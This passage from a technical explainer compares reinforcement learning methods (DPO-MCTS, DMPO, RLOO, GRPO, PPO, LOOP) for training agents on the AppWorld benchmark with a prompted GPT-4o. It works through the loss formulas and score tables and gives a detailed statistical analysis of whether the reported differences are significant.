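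$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid h)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid h)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid h)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training doubles the probability of the better output and halves that of the worse one. The loss then falls to 0.626.

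To apply DPO to single steps, an agent needs two alternatives from the same point in a task. *Agent Q* (2024), a method for training web agents, gets them from Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a branching record of possible runs. Chen and colleagues implemented a simplified version for their DPO-MCTS agent:

1. The search moves down the tree to a point from which to continue, choosing steps by a score that combines past success with how rarely it has tried them.
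2. The model proposes two possible next steps. It carries out one of them and continues until the attempt ends.
3. The reward updates the average value of every step along the path.
4. After up to 30 such rounds, pairs of alternative steps with sufficiently different values go into a store, from which training draws its examples.

*Agent Q* gives the score for choosing a step $y$ at history $h$ as

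$$Q(h,y) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1+N(h')}}$$

where $Q$ is the average reward of attempts that took the step, $N$ counts visits, $h'$ is the point to which the step leads, and $c$ sets how much to explore. After each attempt, the average changes to

$$Q(h,y) \leftarrow \frac{Q(h,y)\,N(h,y)+R}{N(h,y)+1}$$

If a step has an average reward of 0.5 after three attempts, a fourth attempt with a reward of 1 would raise the average to 0.625. In the roommates task, attempts during the search might average 0.9 after a lookup in the phone's contact book and 0.4 after a lookup among Venmo friends. Training would then favour the contact book at that point, without treating the rest of either attempt as good or bad.

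The DPO-MCTS score on AppWorld is not a full test of *Agent Q*, because Chen and colleagues left out the language model that ranks proposed steps by how useful they look. This may matter, since in *Agent Q*'s experiments on booking restaurant tables, a Llama-3-70B agent succeeded in 81.7% of attempts after training with the rankings and 75.2% without them. DPO on entire trajectories, without tree search, reached 71.8%.

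DMPO compares entire rollouts, which makes the algebra harder. After the first step, two rollouts of the same task have different histories, so their normalisers no longer cancel. They may also have different numbers of turns (a turn is one thought and action by the agent). Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, respond with two changes. They penalise departures from the reference model's overall distribution of situations and steps, which needs only a single normaliser, and they adjust for the lengths of the rollouts. For each turn $t$, counting from zero, let $\ell_t$ be the same log-ratio as in DPO, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the agent's output. A rollout with $T$ turns then has the score

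$$S=\sum_t \phi(t,T)\,\ell_t$$

If $S_w$ is the score of the better rollout and $S_l$ that of the worse one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(S_w-S_l)\big)\big]$$

Each turn has the weight

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between zero and one. In a rollout of ten turns with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first turn has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. Early turns count for more because the probability of reaching any later situation depends on them. If an agent identifies the wrong roommates at the start, the mistake affects every later turn.

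*SDPO* (2025), which proposes another version of DPO for conversations, disputes the theory behind this loss. It argues that Shi and colleagues were wrong to apply the preference model to entire trajectories and never justified the length adjustment. Shi and colleagues concede that no loss can rigorously optimise the reward in general multi-turn environments, and call theirs a good approximation. The objections weaken the claim that DMPO finds the best agent in theory, but the loss could still work well in practice.

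For AppWorld, Chen and colleagues sampled two rollouts per task and kept the pair if their rewards differed by more than a threshold. They collected new pairs in each iteration and updated the reference model to match the current agent. The new pairs therefore show mistakes the agent still makes, whereas stored pairs can become outdated.

### Comparing a rollout with others of the same task

The four reinforcement learning methods use the rewards more directly. They build on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, which changes the weights in the direction

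$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The term $\log p_\theta(x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote in rollout $x$. It leaves out the environment's observations, which the agent did not choose. The advantage $A(x)$ is how much better the rollout did than a baseline. Training makes the agent's tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

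Without a baseline, training would raise the probability of every rollout that passed even one test. On average, good rollouts would still become more likely relative to bad ones, but the updates would be noisy because a reward of 0.6 could come from an excellent attempt at a hard task or a poor attempt at an easy one.

RLOO uses the other rollouts of the same task as the baseline. For $K$ rollouts, the advantage of rollout $k$ is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

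$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq k} R_i = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(R_k-\bar{R}\right)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average over all $K$. Leaving the rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, which means that the baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, adopted this estimator for training language models on human preferences. They treat an entire response as a single action, as the reward arrives only at the end.

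GRPO also subtracts the group's average, but then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k-\bar{R}}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Suppose that one of six rollouts passes every test and the other five pass none. For the successful rollout, the average of the others is 0, so its leave-one-out advantage is $1-0=1$. For each failure, the others average $1/5$, so its advantage is $-0.2$. GRPO subtracts the overall average of 0.167 and divides by a standard deviation of 0.373, which gives 2.24 for the success and $-0.45$ for each failure. Other sets of rewards give different results:

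| Rewards of the six rollouts | Leave-one-out: better, worse | GRPO: better, worse |
|---|---|---|
| One 1, five 0 | 1, −0.2 | 2.24, −0.45 |
| Three 1, three 0 | 0.6, −0.6 | 1, −1 |
| Five 1, one 0 | 0.2, −1 | 0.45, −2.24 |
| One 0.83, five 0.67 | 0.17, −0.03 | 2.24, −0.45 |

With both formulas, a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one, and a rare failure gets a larger penalty. If all six rollouts earn the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal. In the last row, one rollout passed five of six tests and the rest passed four. Because of GRPO's division, this difference of one test produces the same advantages as when one rollout solved the task and the others passed nothing. Chen and colleagues' best agent was trained without this division.

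*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics. It sampled 64 answers to each question, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled six rollouts per task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than older methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing answers to the same prompt. Six rollouts give a rougher estimate of the average and standard deviation, but an AppWorld rollout takes far longer to collect than an answer to a mathematics question.

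*DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For each token, the penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta}-\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta}-1$$

This is zero when the two models give the token the same probability, and 0.19 when the trained model gives it twice the reference model's probability. Chen and colleagues trained GRPO agents with and without the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits it.

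Chen and colleagues train their RLOO and GRPO agents strictly on-policy. They update the model once on each batch of rollouts, then use the updated model to collect the next batch. For GRPO, this follows *DeepSeekMath*, which also made one update per batch.

### Predicting the reward with a critic

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which usually gets its baseline from a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from what has happened so far. This prediction can change during a rollout, so different tokens can have different advantages.

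The usual formula for these advantages adds up changes in the critic's prediction $V$:

$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t), \qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

In this formula $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $s_t$ is the text before it, and $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on later predictions. A lower $\lambda$ makes the advantages less noisy but more dependent on the critic's errors. Chen and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel, leaving

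$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.5 at the start of the roommates task and 0.8 once the agent has looked up the right people. If the agent then solves the task and gets a reward of 1, the lookup has an advantage of 0.5 and the later steps 0.2. If it gets no reward, the lookup has an advantage of $-0.5$ and the later steps $-0.8$, so training mostly discourages what the agent did after reaching a promising position.

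This works only if the predictions are good. Chen and colleagues' critic was a small three-layer network that took the agent's internal state as input and needed much less memory than a second language model. They trained it on 2,400 of the base model's rollouts before training the agent. Its mean squared error still mostly stayed above 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at least a tenth of the reward scale. Training quickly diverged with $\lambda$ at 0.95, 0.99 or 0.999. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that lower values of $\lambda$ gave worse results when they trained language models on human preferences, so this problem is not specific to AppWorld.

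A larger critic might have done better. Chen and colleagues list several designs they did not try, including a separate copy of the base model, so their comparison is evidence against this particular critic more than against critics in general.

### Learning more than once from the same rollouts

Collecting 240 rollouts for one update is wasteful. After the first update, however, the rollouts come from a model that no longer exists. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, the probability that the current model gives a token divided by the probability that the sampling model $p_\psi$ gave it:

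$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})}{p_\psi(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})}$$

A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely since the model wrote it. If training kept rewarding the agent for raising the ratio, several updates on the same data could change the model too much. PPO therefore limits, or clips, the benefit:

$$\min\!\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

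The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and an advantage of 1, the objective rises with the ratio up to 1.2 and then stays flat, so making the token even more likely brings no further gain. With an advantage of $-1$, the objective stops improving once the ratio drops below 0.8. The limit does not apply if an update has moved a token the wrong way. For example, a token with an advantage of $-1$ and a ratio of 1.3 has an objective of $-1.3$, so training can still push its probability back down.

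Schulman and colleagues tried clipping limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random agent scores 0 and the best result scores 1. A limit of 0.2 scored highest, at 0.82, while training without any limit scored $-0.39$. Language models may need clipping less, because Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected fewer than 5% of cases in their preference training and that removing it did no meaningful harm. Their models changed slowly between updates, though, so the finding may not hold when a method makes many updates from the same rollouts.

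LOOP combines PPO's clipping with RLOO's advantage, so it needs no critic. An iteration goes as follows:

1. The current agent attempts 40 tasks, six times each, and the unit tests score the attempts.
2. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others for that task. LOOP drops any rollout whose advantage is smaller than 0.01 in size, since it would barely change the model.
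3. The remaining rollouts go into random mini-batches, without regard to which task they came from. Each mini-batch updates the model.
4. The updated agent collects new rollouts.

Chen and colleagues' published training code uses mini-batches of 32, so one pass over 240 rollouts gives up to eight updates, whereas RLOO and GRPO make one. By the last mini-batch, the model has changed several times since the rollouts were collected, so the limit on the ratios starts to matter.

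When each batch is used for only one update, every ratio equals 1 when the update is computed, and LOOP becomes identical to RLOO. McClendon trained agents this way because computing power was limited, and acknowledges that they are effectively RLOO agents, although the paper calls the method LOOP. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of LOOP with GRPO's advantages, which separates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation from that of making several updates.

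### Tokens, turns and trajectories

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of LOOP, which calculate and clip the importance ratio over different amounts of text. The token version averages the clipped objective over $a(x)$, the set of tokens that the agent wrote:

$$L_{\text{token}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|a(x)|}\sum_{t\in a(x)}\min\!\big(\rho_t A,\ A+\epsilon|A|\big)\right]$$

The term $A+\epsilon|A|$ is a shorter way to write the same limit. It equals $1.2A$ for a positive advantage and $0.8A$ for a negative one if $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The trajectory version, which Chen and colleagues call "bandit", multiplies the ratios of all the agent's tokens together and clips the product:

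$$\rho(x)=\prod_{t\in a(x)}\rho_t$$

The turn version does the same within each turn, so a rollout with 15 turns has 15 ratios.

The ratio for a turn is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. Suppose that an agent writes 200 tokens in a turn and that each has become 0.1% more likely. Each token's ratio is 1.001, well below a limit of 1.2, but the ratio for the turn is $1.001^{200}$, or about 1.22, which exceeds it. If the advantage is positive, the agent still learns from all 200 tokens under the token version but from none of them under the turn version. For a trajectory with 3,000 tokens, an average increase of 0.01% per token would give a ratio of 1.35.

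In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less likely, so the changes partly cancel. But a few tokens can still push a long unit over the limit, and the rest of its tokens then stop contributing to the update too. In the token version, a large change in one token's probability affects only that token's update.

The product has a theoretical advantage because it corrects exactly for how much more or less often the current model would produce the entire trajectory than the model that generated it. The token version treats each token separately, so it is only an approximation. Chen and colleagues found that the longer units made training unstable and that their ratios often hit the limit, which is consistent with multiplying many token ratios together.

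In Chen and colleagues' turn-level version, all the turns in a rollout have the same advantage, which comes from the reward at the end, and only the ratio differs between turns. The name "turn-level" can be misleading because it could also mean that each turn has its own reward. In the token-level version, all the tokens likewise have the same advantage, and only their ratios differ. Lambert makes this distinction in a course on reinforcement learning for language models, where he describes GRPO as having a ratio for each token but a single advantage for the entire sequence.

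AgileRL's *LLM REINFORCE*, a documentation page for a software library, uses "turn-level" in the other sense. Its algorithm calculates a separate return for each turn from the rewards at that turn and later. These returns differ between turns only if there are intermediate rewards or later rewards are discounted. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version of GRPO with intermediate rewards, in which a separate model scores every reasoning step and a token's advantage depends on the scores from its own step onwards.

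Suppose an agent logs in to Venmo correctly but then requests money from the wrong Stacy, and the rollout scores below the others. All three versions of LOOP give the login the same negative advantage as the mistaken request. The login can still become more likely over many rollouts if it appears more often in the good ones. PPO's critic could in principle separate the two steps within a single rollout, and DPO-MCTS could do so by comparing different choices of Stacy after the same login.

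## How close did the prompted model come to the trained agents?

With two selected demonstrations in its prompt, GPT-4o solved more Test-N tasks than twelve of the thirteen agents that Chen and colleagues trained, and more Test-C tasks than eight of the thirteen. The table lists all the agents in order of TGC on Test-N. The trained agents' scores are averages over five evaluations by Chen and colleagues, and the two GPT-4o rows come from Gupta and colleagues.

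| Agent | Test-N TGC | Test-N SGC | Test-C TGC | Test-C SGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP (token) | 71.3 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 26.6 |
| **GPT-4o, selected demonstrations (Set-BSR pair)** | **65.8** | **53.6** | **38.7** | **24.8** |
| LOOP (turn) | 64.1 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 26.5 |
| LOOP (token) with normalised rewards | 61.9 | 44.1 | 39.8 | 20.4 |
| DMPO | 59.0 | 36.6 | 36.3 | 18.4 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 59.0 | 35.7 | 42.7 | 21.3 |
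| Expert iteration | 58.3 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 17.6 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 36.8 | 39.5 | 22.4 |
| RLOO | 57.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 17.4 |
| DPO-MCTS | 57.0 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| LOOP (trajectory) | 53.3 | 33.6 | 27.7 | 13.0 |
| PPO with a learned critic | 50.8 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 10.5 |
| **GPT-4o, fixed demonstration** | **50.6** | **30.4** | **33.6** | **18.0** |
| RFT | 47.9 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT-GT | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

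(The KL penalty is the one for moving away from a reference model. "Normalised rewards" means that LOOP used GRPO's advantages.)

On Test-N, only token-level LOOP scored higher than GPT-4o with selected demonstrations. It led by 5.5 points, or about nine of the 168 tasks. The two agents tied on SGC, with 30 of the 56 scenarios completed, so LOOP's extra successes came from scenarios it only partly solved. In the 26 scenarios each left incomplete, LOOP solved about 30 of 78 tasks and GPT-4o about 20.

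GPT-4o did less well on Test-C, where five trained agents solved more tasks than it did. Their leads ranged from 0.8 points (about three tasks) for GRPO to 7.0 points (about 29 tasks) for token-level LOOP. On SGC, only the token-level and turn-level versions of LOOP beat GPT-4o, both by less than two points.

Gupta and colleagues' table makes GPT-4o look slightly better on Test-C because it leaves out GRPO without the KL penalty and LOOP with normalised rewards. It therefore shows three trained agents ahead of GPT-4o instead of five. It also gives DMPO's Test-C SGC as 13.7, which is the DPO-MCTS score from the row above, instead of 18.4. These omissions and the error don't affect GPT-4o's rank on Test-N.

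An older measurement suggests that GPT-4o's scores can vary by a few points depending on who runs the test. Chen and colleagues quote the original AppWorld paper, where GPT-4o scored 48.8 TGC and 32.1 SGC on Test-N, apparently with the same fixed demonstration. Gupta and colleagues' scores for that setup are within two points of these on Test-N, but are higher by 3.4 points of TGC and 5.0 of SGC on Test-C. The prompts differ and the versions of GPT-4o may too, so small gaps between the two groups' results may not reflect the methods they were testing.

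### One training run or three

Training depends heavily on chance because each run draws different tasks and samples different rollouts. Chen and colleagues trained seven of their agents three times each. LOOP's 71.3 comes from the best checkpoint (a saved version of the agent) of the best run. An appendix gives the averages over all three runs, with each run's best checkpoint evaluated five times. The number after each ± is the standard deviation.

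| Agent, average of three training runs | TGC, Test-N | TGC, Test-C | SGC, Test-N | SGC, Test-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP (token) | 66.4 ± 4.8 | 41.7 ± 3.4 | 47.5 ± 5.3 | 24.4 ± 2.5 |
| LOOP (turn) | 61.7 ± 2.6 | 38.0 ± 3.0 | 41.2 ± 4.1 | 22.2 ± 4.3 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 60.2 ± 2.8 | 39.3 ± 3.2 | 36.7 ± 4.2 | 20.5 ± 2.0 |
| LOOP (token) with normalised rewards | 59.6 ± 3.8 | 35.0 ± 5.0 | 42.1 ± 5.4 | 18.6 ± 3.5 |
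| GRPO | 58.0 ± 2.3 | 38.1 ± 2.2 | 36.6 ± 5.1 | 20.2 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO | 56.3 ± 3.1 | 31.9 ± 3.9 | 33.2 ± 5.0 | 15.2 ± 3.0 |
| LOOP (trajectory) | 48.9 ± 7.6 | 27.3 ± 5.9 | 27.5 ± 6.9 | 11.5 ± 4.8 |

Token-level LOOP's average is only 0.6 points above GPT-4o's 65.8, a difference of one task. If the 71.3 run is one of the three, the other two must have averaged about 64.0, slightly below GPT-4o. GPT-4o's SGC on Test-N is 6.1 points higher than LOOP's average. On Test-C, only two of the seven averages are above GPT-4o's TGC of 38.7, and none is above its SGC.

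Chen and colleagues chose the LOOP checkpoint by its score on the dev tasks, so 71.3 is a fair estimate of how well that agent does. A developer who can do three training runs could use the best one. But 66.4 is a better estimate of how well an agent from a single LOOP run does, and it is uncertain by about 2.8 points ($4.8/\sqrt{3}$).

GPT-4o's score of 65.8 may also be a little high. Gupta and colleagues used the dev tasks as demonstrations and compared their selection methods on Test-N itself, and 65.8 is the best method's score. They had expected that method to win, though, which makes it less likely that they picked a lucky result.

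Most of LOOP's spread seems to come from training. Five evaluations of its best checkpoint varied by only 1.3 points, compared with 4.8 when the other two runs are included. For coding agents, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that most of the variation came from noise in the evaluations. Scores on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points across three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs. The paper recommends comparing averages instead of the best of many scores. Not all training on AppWorld varies as much as LOOP's. *ProCredit* (2026), a newer reinforcement learning method, had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.6 points on Test-N across three runs, depending on model size.

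### How much could a different set of tasks change the scores?

AppWorld's creators could have written 168 other tasks of the same kind, and every agent would have scored somewhat differently on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If an agent solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

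$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For GPT-4o on Test-N, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.658 \times 0.342/168} = 0.037$, or 3.7 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from about 59 to 73 and includes the scores of five trained agents, from DMPO to token-level LOOP.

However, comparing two agents requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. LOOP's 71.3 has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the two agents had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{3.7^2 + 3.5^2} = 5.1$ points, and a gap would have to be at least about 10 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

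In fact both agents faced the same tasks. If Test-N happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores go up and the gap between them changes less. Miller's formula for paired results takes this into account:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\text{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

The last term is the correlation between the agents' results on individual tasks. Neither paper reports those results, so the correlation is unknown. If it were 0.5, the standard error would fall from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

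That is close to a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the error of a paired difference is usually about the same as the error of one model's score. In one example, a coding test has 164 questions, almost the size of Test-N. For models that solve half of them, a significant difference is about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. By the same rule, a significant lead on Test-N would be about 7 points, which is still more than LOOP's lead of 5.5.

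### Tasks that come in threes

The calculation so far assumes that the tasks are independent, but the three variants of an AppWorld scenario are nearly the same task. An agent that can do one can often do the others, so 168 tasks carry less information than they seem to. Miller's correction adds up the results within each group before squaring them. It can be written approximately as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

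where $c$ is a scenario, $s_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and $\bar{s}$ is its average score. If the three variants always had the same result, Test-N would be worth only 56 independent tasks, and GPT-4o's standard error would be 6.3 points.

GPT-4o's two scores narrow down the standard error. It solved all three tasks in 30 scenarios, which accounts for 90 of its roughly 110 successes. The other 20 or so are spread over 26 scenarios, with at most two in each. Depending on how evenly they are spread, the formula gives a standard error between 5.1 and 5.7 points, about one and a half times the original figure. The 95% interval then extends 10 or 11 points in each direction.

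Grouping therefore cancels most of the benefit of pairing. If pairing again reduces the standard error of the difference to about that of a single score, LOOP's 5.5-point lead is roughly one standard error, which would not be unusual between two equally good agents.

Test-C is larger, so its scores are more precise. The same calculation gives GPT-4o's TGC a standard error of 3.2 to 3.7 points on Test-C. SGC counts each scenario once, so it needs no correction for grouping, but there are fewer scenarios than tasks. GPT-4o's SGC has a standard error of 6.7 points on Test-N and 3.7 on Test-C.

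### What repeated runs can fix

Running an agent again on the same tasks reduces the luck of individual attempts. It does nothing about the luck of which tasks are in the test. Miller separates the two:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's chance of solving a task, which varies by task, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between attempts at task $i$, and $K$ is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second term.

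Gupta and colleagues don't state how many runs they averaged, but their scores suggest two. A TGC of 65.8% corresponds to 110.5 tasks, and all nine of their average Test-N scores for different selections correspond to a whole or half number of tasks. If there were two runs, the reliable TGC of 61.3% means that GPT-4o solved 103 tasks in both, 15 in only one and 50 in neither.

Because so few results are mixed, variation between attempts makes up only about a fifth of the total variance. If we ignore the grouping into scenarios, a second run lowers the standard error from 3.7 to 3.5 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 3.3. Adding scenarios would therefore reduce the error much more than running GPT-4o more times.

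GPT-4o's low temperature of 0.1 may be the reason. On one coding benchmark, Wang found that the main source of noise was differences between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and differences between attempts at 0.8. But a low temperature does not reliably make agents consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on 500 software engineering tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the agents varied at least as much at a temperature of 0 as at their usual settings.

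LOOP's published score is 71.3 ± 1.3, where the 1.3 measures only how much the score varied when the same checkpoint attempted the same 168 tasks again. LOOP's lead over GPT-4o is about four times the error from repeated attempts, so it is convincing for those exact tasks. But people use a benchmark to learn how an agent would do on similar tasks, and the uncertainty about that is several times larger.

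### Which orderings hold up?

Comparing GPT-4o with thirteen agents also makes it more likely that at least one apparent difference is due to chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that rankings of several models need a correction for this as well as pairing. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 13, which raises the required gap from 1.96 to 2.89 standard errors. Using the larger estimates above, a clear difference in TGC would be about 16.5 points on Test-N or 10.7 on Test-C.

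GPT-4o's lead meets this standard on at least one test set for each of four trained agents: SFT-GT, RFT, PPO with a learned critic, and trajectory-level LOOP. Its lead over trajectory-level LOOP only just qualifies, at 11.0 points on Test-C.

Eight other trained agents scored between 57.0 and 64.1 on Test-N. GPT-4o solved more tasks than each of them, but by at most 8.8 points, less than two standard errors. All eight comparisons use the same GPT-4o score, so if Test-N happens to suit GPT-4o, it would move ahead of all eight agents at once. Beating all eight is therefore weaker evidence than eight independent wins would be. On Test-C, four of the eight solved more tasks than GPT-4o, although only GRPO without the KL penalty is still ahead in the three-run averages, by 0.6 points.

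There is better evidence that GPT-4o was more consistent across the variants of a scenario. It leads six of these eight agents by at least 16.8 points in SGC on Test-N, or about 2.5 standard errors. That would be significant in a single planned comparison, but only the 21.8-point lead over DPO-MCTS meets the stricter standard. Gupta and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can outperform all but the best trained agents. This therefore describes the Test-N scores accurately, but is too strong as a general ranking.

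It is unclear whether GPT-4o or token-level LOOP is better on Test-N. The best evidence for LOOP comes from Test-C, where its selected checkpoint leads by 7.0 points, or about two standard errors. The lead falls to 3.0 points across all three training runs. Even a statistically significant lead for one checkpoint would not show that the training method is better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared single scores from pairs of identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons were significant at the 5% level, because the test detects differences between two particular runs whether they come from the method or from luck.

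## Did the method or the model make the difference?

The prompted GPT-4o and the LOOP-trained Qwen2.5-32B differ in both the model and the method. Separating the two would take a test of each model with each method, and half of that experiment is missing. These are the TGC scores on Test-N:

| Model | Fixed demonstration | Selected demonstrations | Reinforcement learning (LOOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
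| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 65.8 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.2 | not run | 71.3 |

Chen and colleagues could not have run LOOP on GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not released its weights. But Qwen2.5-32B is free to download, so prompting it with selected demonstrations would be a fairly easy experiment.

Let $x$ be the score that Qwen2.5-32B would get with selected demonstrations. LOOP's lead of 5.5 points over the prompted GPT-4o then splits into an effect of the method and an effect of the model:

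$$71.3 - 65.8 = \underbrace{(71.3 - x)}_{\text{LOOP instead of demonstrations, on Qwen}} - \underbrace{(65.8 - x)}_{\text{GPT-4o instead of Qwen, with demonstrations}}$$

If Qwen's score with demonstrations, $x$, were 70, LOOP and demonstrations would be nearly equal on Qwen, and GPT-4o would be slightly worse than Qwen at using demonstrations. If $x$ were 50, LOOP would beat demonstrations by 21.3 points on Qwen, and using demonstrations with the more capable GPT-4o would close 15.8 points of that gap. The published scores fit both cases equally well.

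### What the gains show

Comparing gains instead of final scores seems to avoid the problem. Selected demonstrations raised GPT-4o's score by 15.2 points, and LOOP raised Qwen's by 32.1 points, or by 27.2 averaged over its three training runs. Both baselines had one fixed demonstration in the prompt.

But each gain shows only what one method did for one model. LOOP also had more failures to remove, because Qwen failed 60.8% of the tasks before training, while GPT-4o failed 49.4% without demonstrations. This doesn't explain the whole difference in gains, because LOOP also removed a larger share of the failures: 53% of Qwen's, compared with the 31% of GPT-4o's that the demonstrations removed.

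Qwen and GPT-4o may also have failed in different ways. Chen and colleagues found that untrained Qwen gave up on about 23% of failed API calls, and that training reduced this to about 8%. Untrained Qwen also often invented placeholder passwords instead of looking up the real ones. If GPT-4o had fewer of these habits, reinforcement learning would have less to correct and might raise its score by much less than 32 points. Neither paper measured how often GPT-4o made such mistakes.

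The result also depends on which training method demonstrations are compared with. Their gain is much smaller than LOOP's but much larger than that of rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which raised Qwen's score by only 8.7 points. RFT is the closest counterpart to demonstrations, since it also uses a model's own successful attempts at the practice tasks.

### Other differences between the experiments

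The two groups also set up their agents differently:

| | Prompted GPT-4o | LOOP-trained Qwen | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks | 141, from train and dev | 72, from train; dev only for choosing checkpoints | GPT-4o |
| Practice attempts | one per round until solved | about 20,000 in a full run | Qwen |
| Context | limit set to 1,000,000 tokens | up to about 32,000 tokens per task | GPT-4o |
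| Output per step | 2,000 tokens | 1,500 tokens | GPT-4o, slightly |
| Prompt | detailed guidelines | task repeated after each observation | unclear |
| Test attempts | apparently two | five | neither |

With the dev set included, Gupta and colleagues had solutions from 48 scenarios, compared with LOOP's 24, so a test task was more likely to have a close match among them. The advantage may be small, since *Inference-Time Distillation* found that a pool of only five trajectories helped GPT-4.1-mini substantially.

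LOOP, on the other hand, used many more attempts per task. Gupta and colleagues stopped at the first solution of each task, while Chen and colleagues' best run lasted about 90 iterations of up to 240 rollouts. The difference is partly inherent in the methods, since a prompt has room for only a few trajectories, while training can draw on thousands. But a developer could also use 20,000 attempts to find better demonstrations, which Gupta and colleagues didn't try.

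The context setting of 1,000,000 tokens far exceeds the 128,000 that GPT-4o accepts, so the model's own limit applied. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on AppWorld under two sets of limits. Without training, the model solved 22.8% of Test-N tasks with 50 turns and 32,000 tokens, and 32.4% with 100 turns and 61,000 tokens. After training, the same change raised its score by only 3.7 points. GPT-4o and the LOOP agent both had 50 steps, so the difference in context alone should matter less than these figures suggest. The output limit probably matters even less, because most steps are much shorter than 1,500 tokens.

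The effect of the prompts is harder to judge. Gupta and colleagues instruct the agent to take one action at a time, to read an API's specification before calling it and to look for friends and family in the phone app. Qwen often failed to do these things before training and learned them through LOOP. GPT-4o also had these guidelines with the fixed demonstration, so they can't explain its gain of 15.2 points, but they may have raised its scores in both conditions.

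The number of test attempts affects only how precise the scores are. Each of the other differences could raise or lower the scores by a few points, and nobody has measured their effects for these two agents. Experiments on a single model avoid most of these problems.

### The same trajectories in the prompt and in the weights

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, came close to the ideal test. They gave Qwen2.5-7B trajectories from the same source in two ways, as examples in its prompt and as training data. They used ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, which has a scripted expert that can generate trajectories.

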